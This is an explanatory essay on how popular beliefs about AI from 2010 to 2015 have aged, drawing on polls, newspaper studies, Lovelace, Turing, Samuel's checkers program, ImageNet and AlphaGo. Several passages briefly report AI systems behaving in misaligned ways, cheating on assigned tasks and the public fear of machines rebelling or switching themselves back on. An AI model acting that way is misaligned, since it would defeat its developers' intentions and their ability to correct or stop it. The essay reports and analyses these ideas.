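# How well popular beliefs about AI risk from 2010 to 2015 have aged

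## What the public believed about AI between 2010 and 2015, and how to check it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things for which people need intelligence, such as understanding speech, translating a sentence or choosing a medical treatment. The term also covers the resulting systems. The field goes back to the 1950s, but between 2010 and 2015 most people knew it from films, news stories and a few gadgets. They still had fairly definite ideas about what such machines were, what they could never do and what would make them dangerous. Enough has happened since to test many of those ideas, but the first step is to find out who held them, and there is little evidence on that.

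### The AI that people could see

The most famous AI between 2010 and 2015 was Watson, a question-answering computer that IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In February 2011 Watson finished a televised match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the show's history. More than 200 IBM researchers had worked on it for four years, according to PBS's *Watson Wins* (2011). IBM's earlier computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but sceptics played down that win because they saw chess as a complicated mathematics problem. Watson's win was harder to dismiss because *Jeopardy!* clues contain puns, slang and jokes. Jennings conceded by writing on his screen that he welcomed "our new computer overlords", a line from *The Simpsons*, and Markoff's *New York Times* report, *Computer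 Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (2011), quoted the remark near the top. The idea of machines taking over was familiar enough in 2011 to work as a joke on a quiz show.

Later that year Apple released Siri, an assistant that answers spoken requests, as part of the iPhone. Google was already testing driverless-car prototypes on public roads. When the Monmouth University Polling Institute surveyed American adults in spring 2015, 61% owned a phone or other device with voice recognition. Much of the rest of the public's idea of AI came from films, mostly older ones. Interviewers for CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) telephoned 1,021 American adults that February and asked which film about AI was the best. *I, Robot* (2004) got 27% and *The Terminator* (1984) got 18%, against 4% for the recent *Ex Machina*. One in five had seen none of the films listed.

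Few people who talked to Siri knew how a computer recognises speech or were familiar with the technical terms. In machine learning, developers adjust a program's behaviour using examples instead of writing out every rule. A common method uses a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight, which is set during training. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text and usually train further to follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

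Deep learning has been the basis of nearly all leading AI since 2012, when a deep network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Because that date falls in the middle of the period, "before deep learning" here means before the public noticed the technology, not before it existed. In January and February 2016, more than three years later, Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people face to face across the UK for the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. Only 9% recognised the term "machine learning", while 76% had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions, according to DataEthics' *9% Surveyed Brits Recognized Machine Learning*. Most people knew of the products but did not know what technology was inside them. They had a folk model, an everyday picture of how something works that people form without having studied it.

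### What Americans told pollsters in 2015

The most useful poll of the period is Monmouth's, which ran from 30 March to 2 April 2015. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,005 American adults, 703 on landlines and 302 on mobile phones, and Monmouth weighted the answers by region, age, education, gender and race to match the census. With *n* respondents, the sampling error at 95% confidence is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 3.1 percentage points for 1,005 people. Results for subgroups are much less precise.

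Seventy percent had heard of the term "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so three in ten of the people who went on to judge AI had never heard its name before the phone call. The share who had heard of it ranged from 59% among people with no more than a high-school education to 86% among college graduates. Interviewers then defined AI as the ability of machines to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans, and asked how much people had heard about recent developments. Only 12% had heard a lot, 53% a little and 35% nothing at all.

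The central question began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", and respondents were asked whether this would do more good than harm to society, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of each. Eleven percent chose more good, 42% more harm and 43% equal amounts, and 4% did not know. Most respondents owned a device with voice recognition, but the "if" made AI sound like something that scientists might or might not manage one day. The answers are therefore about a hypothetical thinking machine, not Siri or the software that was by then sorting people's photographs.

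Another firm, Cambridge Reports, had asked the same question in 1987. Then, 20% expected more good, 39% more harm and 29% equal amounts, while 12% gave none of those answers. Monmouth fairly called the later result slightly more pessimistic, though the three-point rise in "more harm" could be sampling error. The other responses changed more. The share expecting more good nearly halved, the share expecting equal amounts grew by 14 points, and far fewer people gave none of the three answers. Pessimism about AI was already common well before the 2010s.

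It also lasted beyond 2015. Monmouth asked 805 people the same question in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that its editors have kept updating, gives the result as 9% more good and 41% more harm. Neither figure had moved by more than the margin of error in eight years, despite very fast technical change. Surveys that word the question differently give less consistent results. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on* (2026), from February and March 2026, 29% of Americans called AI's effect on society positive and 43% negative. By then respondents were judging effects they had lived through, so it would be a mistake to read the difference between 11% and 29% as growing optimism.

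In 2015, people who knew more about AI were less pessimistic about it. Among those who had heard a lot about recent developments, 33% expected more harm than good, compared with 51% of those who had heard nothing. The first group contained only about 120 people, giving it a margin of error of roughly nine points, but the 18-point gap is still too wide to be due to chance alone. Knowledge may not explain the gap, however, because college graduates had heard more about AI and were also less pessimistic (31% expected more harm), and the published figures do not separate the effects of education and knowledge. Even in the best-informed group, only 19% expected more good than harm.

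Monmouth also asked about jobs, five possible uses of intelligent machines and a threat to human existence. All of these questions concern outcomes or approval. An outcome belief is about what will happen, such as "AI will eliminate jobs", while a mechanism belief is about how or why it will happen, such as "robots will replace factory workers first". Monmouth did not ask people what they imagined an AI to be, how it would come to do harm or what would have to happen first. Those are the parts of a folk model that later events can show to be wrong.

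Answers also depended on small changes in what people were asked about. In February and March 2012, fieldworkers for the European Commission's *Eurobarometer 77.1* (2013) asked people across the European Union about robots. More than two-thirds had a positive view of them, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012), though worry about jobs was also widespread. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* puts the positive share at 64% in a second European survey in late 2014. The gap between these figures and Monmouth's 11% is more likely due to differences in the questions than to greater optimism in Europe. A European could approve of robots in general while expecting some harm from them, whereas Monmouth offered a middle answer, which 43% of Americans chose. It is also easier to like a robot that does dangerous or heavy work than a machine that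 thinks for itself.

### What the newspapers printed

Newspapers offer a longer and more optimistic record. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in total. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it.

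Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Over the full thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so even mildly positive articles qualified. Fast and Horvitz had hoped to use the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion, and they cite two polls that they interpret as agreeing with it. Monmouth's poll, however, found almost four pessimists for every optimist. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a reporter describing a new gadget writes hopefully about that gadget, while a poll respondent gives a view of where AI is heading overall. But the contrast does show that public belief cannot be inferred directly from the tone of the press.

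Specific worries followed a different trend from the general tone. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Fast and Horvitz gave the workers who identified these mentions examples from film, such as Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*. The trend is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year.

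The tagging also contains some errors. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one of the three workers ticked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by reading the flagged paragraphs themselves, and found that 81% were tagged correctly. Requiring two votes removed every false alarm but lost 41% of the genuine cases, which is a lot when cases are rare, so they kept the looser rule. If about one tag in five was wrong throughout the thirty years, the measured level of concern is too high in every decade, but the upward trend still holds.

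To check the trend outside the newspaper, the researchers trained a program on the tagged paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Talk of losing control followed much the same trend there, which is some evidence that the pattern was not peculiar to one newspaper. It is weaker evidence about the public at large, because Reddit users who bring up AI are not a representative sample.

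The *Times* attaches subject keywords to its articles, and Fast and Horvitz looked for those that appeared unusually often with AI in each five- or six-year period. Their sample for the late 1980s includes "space weapons", and the one for 2005 to 2009 includes "search engines" and "voice recognition systems". For 2010 to 2015 they list driverless vehicles, empathy, start-ups, computer vision, quantum computing, cloud computing, doomsday, prostheses and e-learning. This list doesn't show that people thought AI would need quantum computing, lack empathy or bring about doomsday. A keyword had to be among the fifty most strongly associated with AI in its period, but it needed to occur on only two AI articles in those six years. Keywords also don't show the writer's opinion. An article about a machine that reads facial expressions and an article about why machines will never care for anyone could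 both be tagged "empathy".

### Beliefs that nobody counted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists 45 good-quality surveys of American opinion on AI. The earliest is Monmouth's 2015 poll, and the next dates from 2017. Much of what people now say about public beliefs from 2010 to 2015 therefore rests on later surveys or on no survey.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) measured how many people associated AI with robots. It surveyed 1,078 members of a UK online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Unlike Monmouth, it asked people to describe AI in their own words before giving them a definition. Of the 622 who did so, 156 (25%) mentioned robots, and 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, most often *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which had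 six mentions to two for *The Terminator*. The survey came out four years after 2015, by which time AI had been in the news a great deal, so the share who pictured robots in 2012 may have been higher. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) concluded from earlier research that many people still struggle to tell machine learning, robotics and automation apart.

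The belief that "machines can't learn" is harder to measure. The closest evidence comes from Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), for which researchers followed the 2016 survey with weekend workshops in Birmingham and London and two evening groups elsewhere. Participants tended to regard learning as something humans do, and many needed time to see how a program that learns differs from one that follows instructions. One person in Birmingham objected, "There's no way a computer can learn to make its own decisions." The researchers note that such workshops can show why people hold a view but can't establish how many hold it. Some people did hold this belief in early 2016, but we don't know how common it was.

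In June 1971, Canadian pollsters asked 1,030 people something close to this for a government department. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) gives the results. Just 14% agreed that computers can think the way humans can, and 16% saw the computer as an intelligent machine, yet 53% felt there was almost no limit to what computers can do. At least 39% (53 minus 14) therefore saw almost no limit to computers without agreeing that they can think like humans. People who denied that machines could think did not necessarily expect little from them, although a Canadian sample from 1971 cannot fill a gap in the record for 2013.

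CBS conducted its poll in February 2016, a few weeks after the period ended. Eight in ten Americans thought computers could never be truly alive, and 53% thought computers would never be able to tell right from wrong. Opinion is unlikely to have changed much in those few weeks, so these figures are probably a fair guide to the end of the period.

No such figure exists for the quantum route, the idea that human-level AI, meaning AI about as good as people at most intellectual work, would have to wait for quantum computers. The idea drew on the promise of a quantum speedup, where a quantum computer solves a problem in fewer steps than the best ordinary computer. Physics World's *UK public has little understanding of quantum technologies, says survey* describes an exercise with 77 people in late 2017 as one of the first public dialogues on the subject, and most of the 77 knew very little at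 the start. A later survey of 1,013 people in the UK, for the Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub's *Public dialogue on quantum computing*, found that 60% had heard of quantum computers, but about half of those knew hardly anything beyond the name. The first European survey of attitudes to quantum technology, with results for adults in France and Germany, came later still, in April 2025, according to Electronic Specifier's *New survey reveals public support for quantum science and technology* (2025). With awareness this low years later, the quantum route can hardly have been a mass belief in 2013. It probably belonged to people who read technology news and argued about it online. This is an inference from low awareness, since no known poll covered the belief itself.

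The table shows how much anyone measured the public's beliefs. "No" in the middle column means that no known poll of the public in those years included the question.

| Belief | Measured, 2010 to 2015? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | Yes (US) | Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2015 |
| AI would hurt jobs | Yes (US) | The same poll |
| AI could threaten human existence | Yes (US) | The same poll |
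| Computers will never be alive or know right from wrong | No | CBS News, February 2016 |
| AI means robots | No | Cave and colleagues, 2019 |
| Machines cannot learn | No | Workshops by Ipsos MORI, 2016 |
| AI will need quantum computers | No | A newspaper keyword in Fast and Horvitz |
| Machines will rebel once they are self-aware | No | None on the link itself |

### How to check an old belief

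A popular belief usually makes several claims in one sentence, and some can prove right while others prove wrong. It helps to separate four parts. The outcome is what will happen, and the mechanism is how or why. The condition is anything that has to happen first, often introduced by a word like "once" or "until". The date is when the outcome will happen, and it is nearly always missing.

Separating the parts matters because people can be right about an outcome for reasons that have nothing to do with what brought it about. A person who expected the right trouble from the wrong source deserves some credit for the forecast, but would have watched for the wrong warning signs and paid for the wrong precautions. Each belief gets one of four verdicts, as things stood in December 2026:

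- Held: the outcome came about, and broadly in the way people expected, if they had a way in mind.
- Failed: the outcome did not come about by its date, or events showed the claim to be false.
- Held for a different reason: the outcome came about, but the mechanism or the condition was wrong.
- Undecided: the evidence does not settle it, or the claim is too loose for evidence to settle.

The form of a claim limits whether it can be proved true or false. "Computers will never do X" is proved false by the first computer that does X, but no number of years without such a computer can prove it true. "Computers will do X some day" could be proved true at any time but can never quite be proved false. Old beliefs about AI's limits mostly have the first form, and old beliefs about its dangers mostly have the second. So the sceptics look worse as time passes and the worriers do not, regardless of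 who reasoned better. An undated warning that has not come true should count as undecided, not as a point in its author's favour.

Attitudes need different handling from predictions because many of them contain no forecast. Someone who calls a use of AI a bad idea has not made a prediction. Someone may be very worried about an event while giving it only a one-in-fifty chance, and the worry was not necessarily foolish if the event doesn't happen. Even "more harm than good" is only partly a forecast, since two people who agree on every fact may weigh the harms and benefits differently. Monmouth's 42% is best treated as a record of opinion, and judging it right or wrong would not tell us much.

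Hindsight is the bigger danger. People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious, and to remember those who missed it as more foolish than they were. One precaution is to quote each belief exactly as a dated source worded it. Another is to decide what would make the belief true before looking at what happened. "AI will get out of hand" is so vague that a reader who chooses its meaning after seeing events up to 2026 can make it either true or false.

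Quotations are a poor guide to what the public believed, because those that still circulate are mostly the ones that turned out to be strikingly right or wrong. In a short classroom news item about Watson's victory, published by HM Current Events in 2011, the writer noted that human scientists had programmed all of Watson's algorithms. The writer also cited the linguist Noam Chomsky, who compared Watson to "a bigger steamroller", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that AI would surpass unaided human intelligence. From this one article, someone could quote Chomsky to argue that people in 2011 were complacent, or Kurzweil to argue that they were carried away. A quotation proves that somebody held a view on a certain date, but a poll is needed to estimate how many people held it.

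The views of Chomsky and Kurzweil were not public opinion, either. Expert and popular opinion often appear in the same document and are easy to confuse. Monmouth's press release, for example, includes computer scientist Richard Scherl's assurance that a huge gap remained between what machines could do and human-level intelligence. That is evidence of one specialist's view in April 2015, not of what the 1,005 people in the sample believed, and it would be unfair to blame either for the other's mistakes.

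### A worked case: robots that turn on us

"Robots will turn on us once they become self-aware" is perhaps the most familiar idea about AI that people in this period inherited. The predicted outcome is that machines act against the people who made or use them. The supposed mechanism is that a machine, once self-aware, comes to want something for itself, such as survival or freedom, and rebels to get it. The popular version has no date. *Terminator 2* (1991) gave one, 29 August 1997, but no such event happened that day.

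The polls don't directly measure how many people believed that a machine would need to be self-aware to rebel. Cave and colleagues included a story they called "Uprising", which 44% of their sample had come across. Thirty percent thought it likely to come true, and 16% thought it unlikely. But respondents read only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, with no mention of rebellion or self-awareness. The CBS pollsters did use the word "self-aware", in a light-hearted question about what such a computer would think about most. The top answers were the meaning of life, with 28%, and how overworked it was, with 27%. They also asked whether AI devices should come with an off button. Sixty-eight percent called that a good idea, and 15% called it pointless because the machines would just turn themselves back on. That 15% is the closest thing to a count of people who expected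 defiance, but nobody asked them whether the machine would need to be self-aware to do it.

Eight in ten people in the same poll thought that computers could never be truly alive. Some of them might still have thought that computers could become self-aware, which is a different thing. But quite possibly many people accepted the sentence as a rule about fictional robots ("if they woke up, they would turn on us") and never expected machines to become self-aware. They would then have held a mechanism belief without making a forecast.

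To check the sentence, we have to choose between two sensible readings of "turn on us". The weak reading is misaligned behaviour, in which an AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The strong reading is loss of control. A program that cheats on its assigned task fits the weak reading but falls far short of the strong one.

In the films, a "self-aware" machine is conscious, or sentient, meaning that it has experiences, and it also has a sense of itself as someone with interests to defend. No agreed test exists for whether a machine has experiences, so nobody can prove that a misbehaving machine had none. We can still ask whether self-awareness helps explain what the machine did. If the way developers trained or instructed it is enough to account for its behavior, the explanation doesn't need self-awareness. A believer can reply that the machine was secretly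 conscious, but the belief then no longer provides a warning sign to watch for.

Since 2015, researchers have recorded misaligned behaviour in AI systems and traced some cases to training and instructions. Nobody has shown that any of these systems had experiences, so on the weak reading the belief held, but for a different reason. The word "robots" aged badly, because much of the behaviour occurred in programs without bodies. On the strong reading, the belief is undecided, because people have not lost control of AI in general but the belief gave no date. It would have failed if it had said "by 2020".

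## "A computer only does what it is told": machine learning from 2012 onward

People who dismissed the idea of rebellious robots argued that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to. If so, a machine can't learn anything its programmers didn't already know, and it won't turn on anyone unless somebody programs it to. Between 2010 and 2015 this argument, by then about 170 years old, sounded like technical common sense, but computer scientists had built the first counterexamples in the 1950s.

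### Where the belief came from

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. But in another note she pointed out that it could solve a problem nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform. Later readers took her remark about one design as a law about all computers. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* still calls it "the basis of our understanding of what computers are and can be".

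Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered her a century later. Turing (1950) granted that nothing in Lovelace's day would have suggested a machine that learns. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can learn, the Analytical Engine could have learned too. Some people put the objection differently, saying that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time. He thought these critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still not know what it will print.

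Turing also suggested writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly with signals for reward and punishment. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. He had tried this on a small scale, without much success. He argued that a computer that follows fixed rules can still learn, because its rules for learning stay the same and the rules they adjust are only temporary. He added that the machine's teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

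Turing's reply did not settle the matter for most people. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was still arguing against the old idea 17 years later. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967), he called it a false but "popular, widespread" belief.

Writers still expressed this belief after 2010. A few weeks after Watson's quiz-show victory in 2011, the magazine Full Stop reported the literary scholar Stanley Fish's argument that AI depends on rules and cannot bend them. In November 2013 the blogger SelfAwarePatterns (2013) wrote of the computer in *Why an AI revolt is unlikely*, "Unless programmed to have a goal, it has none." In December 2014, days after Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, Keller (2014), a science-education editor at an online journal, told readers that "you have to tell a computer exactly what to do". He argued that to program a computer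 to write his article, they would have to break every choice of idea, sentence and word into steps that a four-year-old could follow, and that nobody knew how to do that.

Some specialists said similar things. In *No, AI Won't Kill Us All*, Bertolucci (2015) interviewed Akli Adjaoute, who had a doctorate in AI and ran a company selling machine-learning software. Adjaoute thought that computers have no imagination and just carry out instructions very fast. In Edge's *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), the veteran AI researcher Roger Schank listed what a useful robot servant would need, including the ability to learn from its mistakes, and called all of it "way beyond anything we can do". Adjaoute and Schank obviously knew about machine learning, but they thought it was shallow, a matter of counting without understanding. Keller's claim was stronger, because it ruled out any program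 that works out its own steps.

### A program that outplayed its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already built such a program in the 1950s. It played checkers (draughts) by looking a few moves ahead and scoring each position it could reach. The score was a sum of features of the board, such as the difference in the number of pieces, each multiplied by a number for its importance. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (July 1959) that he had given the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. He did not tell it the right multipliers, or even whether a feature was good or bad. The program could play both sides of the board, which helped most early in its learning. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, it could play better than Samuel.

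"Machines cannot learn" therefore gets the verdict failed, and it had failed half a century before Keller wrote.

Samuel's paper also contains the best argument for the belief, which is that Samuel told the program what counted as playing well, even though he did not tell it how to play well. He fixed one term of the score himself, the one that rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the object is to lose, and learning would make it better at losing.

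Samuel pressed this point the following year in a public dispute with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that designers of such machines lose an effective understanding of many of the steps behind the machines' conclusions, so they might not foresee a harmful result in time to intervene. Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

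Arthur Samuel, who built the most famous learning program of the time, defended the saying that a computer only does what it is told. He was right that his program had no goal except the one he gave it. But that does not answer Wiener's worry about foresight, because a programmer can supply the goal and all the rules for learning and still not know what the machine will do.

### How a program finds a number that nobody typed in

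The simplest case of training uses a model with one weight, *w*. The model multiplies its input *x* by *w* and outputs the result. The developer supplies one example, in which an input of 2 should produce an output of 6. The weight starts at 0.

1. The program computes its output, 0 × 2 = 0, which is 6 too low.
2. It squares the difference to get the error, (*wx* − 6)² = 36. Squaring makes errors in both directions positive and penalises large ones more.
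3. It works out how the error would change if *w* rose slightly. Calculus gives this slope as 2*x*(*wx* − 6), which here is 2 × 2 × (−6) = −24. The minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the error.
4. It multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight: 0 − 0.1 × (−24) = 2.4.

The program then repeats these steps from the new weight.

| Updates so far | Weight | Output for input 2 | Squared error |
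|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 |
| 3 | 2.976 | 5.952 | 0.0023 |

Each update removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 3. The developer typed in 2, 6, 0, 0.1 and the update rule, but not 3. With a step size above 0.25, the weight would overshoot 3 by more each time.

A sceptic can fairly object that the 3 was in the example all along, since 6 divided by 2 is 3. But Turing's point applies here too, because somebody still had to work out the answer, even though it followed from what the developer supplied. Anyone can do that in their head for one weight, but nobody can do it for millions of weights and millions of examples without running the training.

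Given an input of 5, the trained model outputs about 15. If the developer had chosen a model that adds a number to its input instead of multiplying, training would have found 4, because 2 + 4 = 6, and an input of 5 would have given 9. The developer specified an output only for 2, and both models fit that example perfectly, but they give different outputs for 5.

### From one weight to sixty million

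A neural network repeats this arithmetic on a huge scale. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Without a step like this, many layers could do no more than one. Training uses a method called backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find the slope for every weight. The program then moves each weight a little, as in the example, and goes on to the next batch of data. For a network that labels photographs, the input is the brightness and colour of each dot and the target is the right label. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the target is the next word or part of a word.

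Samuel knew about neural networks but chose not to use them. He thought they might one day lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the ones engineers could build in 1959 were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. By 2012, computers were fast enough and datasets large enough to train much larger networks.

The 2012 ImageNet contest was the test that convinced most researchers. Each entry had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen tools, after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. An entry could make five guesses for each photograph, and missing with all five counted as an error. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered deep networks with about 60 million weights each and got an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up's rate was 26.2%, slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner.

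The other leading entries also used machine learning, but only for the last stage. Their developers had designed the earlier stages by hand, deciding which kinds of edges and textures the program should measure. The Toronto networks learned those stages from the photographs as well. People recognise dogs easily but struggle to explain how they do it, so a program that needs exact instructions is limited by what people can put into words. The contest showed that a computer did better when people stopped trying to write those instructions. This result answered the challenge Keller set two years later, though few people outside the field had noticed it by then. Today's language models write articles like his in seconds, without anyone having broken the task down into steps a four-year-old could follow.

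The London company DeepMind then used deep learning to play old Atari video games. Its program received the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick moves, but no description of the game. It tried moves, and training strengthened those that led to higher scores, much as Turing had proposed. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall. By early 2015 DeepMind had published results for 49 games, with a separate network trained for each. In more than half, the program scored at least 75% as much as a professional games tester. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before scoring, it scored zero because it never earned any points to learn from.

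### How long Go was supposed to hold out

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Chess programs had beaten the best human players by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions with a formula based largely on counting pieces. Go allows far more moves, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead. Strong players often said they judged a position by feel.

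In 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the *New York Times* carried a forecast that it might be "a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go. In April 2014, Wei's *Notch one more for computers* cited that forecast alongside the news that a program called Crazy Stone had defeated Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion. Crazy Stone had needed a head start of four stones. When *Wired* asked its programmer, Rémi Coulom, in May 2014 how long it would take to win without one, he guessed perhaps ten years and added that he did not like making predictions. In July, *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reported that the game still stymied the best programs, but suggested that methods using randomness might help. Later that year, Crazy Stone lost a match on even terms to the German amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*,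 no stronger player had ever agreed to a serious match against a program on even terms.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. The announcement by DeepMind's parent company, Google, also titled *AlphaGo*, noted that computers had until then played only as well as amateurs. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. This was 22 months after Coulom's estimate of ten years and less than nineteen years after the estimate of a hundred.

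AlphaGo learned the judgement that nobody could write down. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They used the results of those games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. Because AlphaGo had started from human games, one could still say that it was repeating what people had put in. That objection did not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in October 2017. It began with the rules and random play and used no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

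Coulom and the three researchers writing in 2014 knew that programs could learn, and none of them said that Go was out of reach, so it would be unfair to use these results against them. They were wrong about the date, probably because they judged by the steady progress of existing programs, before deep learning brought a sudden jump. The claim, taken from Lovelace, that computers cannot "originate" anything has held up less well. AlphaGo Zero found strong moves that contradicted centuries of human teaching, and AI systems have since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove.

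People who accepted that machines learn could still underestimate where it would lead. In 2016 a German technology writer listed the limits of AI, including that it worked only in narrow fields, could not understand information and was not creative. In *AI Took a Different Path Than I Expected*, jdinkla (2025) revisited the list in December 2025 and judged that the claims about understanding and creativity had proved wrong for practical purposes, and that the claim about narrowness had become hard to defend. In 2016 it seemed implausible that a program could gain such broad abilities from the statistics of text alone.

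### What people still decide

The old belief is right in the sense that people set up the training and pick the target. A developer chooses the kind of network, the data, the measure of error, the step size and when to stop. For AlphaGo Zero, people supplied the rules of Go and the aim of winning. A language model's developers decide which text it trains on and which answers to reward afterwards. None of these systems chooses its own subject to study. The belief still holds in this sense for almost all AI in 2026, even though AI systems now do much of the programming involved.

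But that is a much weaker claim than the one people used to make. A school decides what to teach and how to mark the exams, yet its pupils still do things it never told them to do.

The older picture remains popular. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey that asked Americans what an AI chatbot does when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% correctly answered that it guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. In all three wrong answers, somebody has written the reply or stored it beforehand. That is close to Samuel's "nothing comes out which has not been put in". This belief leads people to trust a chatbot's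 facts more than they should.

### Learning after release

For most AI products, developers train a model, fix its weights and then release it. Everyone who uses that version uses the same weights, and conversations do not change them, although many people imagine that the model changes a little with each one. This was still normal for chatbots and agents in late 2026.

A chatbot can nevertheless learn within a conversation. If a user invents a word and explains it, the chatbot can then use the word correctly, because the explanation is part of the model's input. Many products also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If someone complains that a recipe was too salty, the assistant can take that into account the following week. This covers a small part of what Schank said a servant would need, but what the assistant has learned is stored in the notes and is lost if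 they are deleted. More lasting changes come when the developer trains a new version, sometimes on users' conversations.

There are good reasons to keep the weights fixed. Training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989 and have only partly solved it. A model that keeps changing is also hard to test, because the version in use differs slightly from the one that passed the safety tests. Users may also teach it the wrong things. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse.

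Continual learning is routine where the task is narrow and feedback is plentiful. In 2013 Google engineers described a system for predicting clicks on advertisements that updated its weights from a constant stream of new data. The system learned from whether users clicked on each advertisement or ignored it, at a time when people were saying that computers cannot learn. In 2025 Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported that it was retraining its code-completion model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. Getting general-purpose models to learn on the job as a new employee does was still a research problem in 2026.

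### Why nobody can read off what a trained network will do

People who wrote about risk used the old belief mainly to argue that humans could control machines. Keller argued that we can limit what machines do "because we are the ones who create the instructions". SelfAwarePatterns thought it extremely unlikely that a machine would acquire a survival instinct by accident, so somebody would have to program one in, and could just as well program in something safer. The blogger allowed for unintended consequences but expected most to be ordinary malfunctions in which the system stops working.

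This reasoning depends on programmers being able to read their code and see what it will do. That is only partly true even of ordinary software. Minsky observed in 1967 that when several people keep patching a large program, each of them loses track of the details and "begins to hope instead of know". Still, a programmer can trace an ordinary program line by line and find the instruction behind a given action. The code people write for a neural network describes how to train and run it, but the trained network's behaviour depends on weights that no person chose.

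A developer can open the file and look at any of the weights, but a weight of 0.013 means nothing by itself because its effect depends on the others. Low training error is also a limited guide to how a model will behave, as the multiplying and adding models showed with an input of 5. A network can also go wrong without crashing. Samuel's give-away player, for example, would have competently pursued the wrong result. Researchers have since found language models behaving in misaligned ways that no programmer wrote into them. The claim that a machine will do harm only if somebody programs the harm in is therefore rated as failed.

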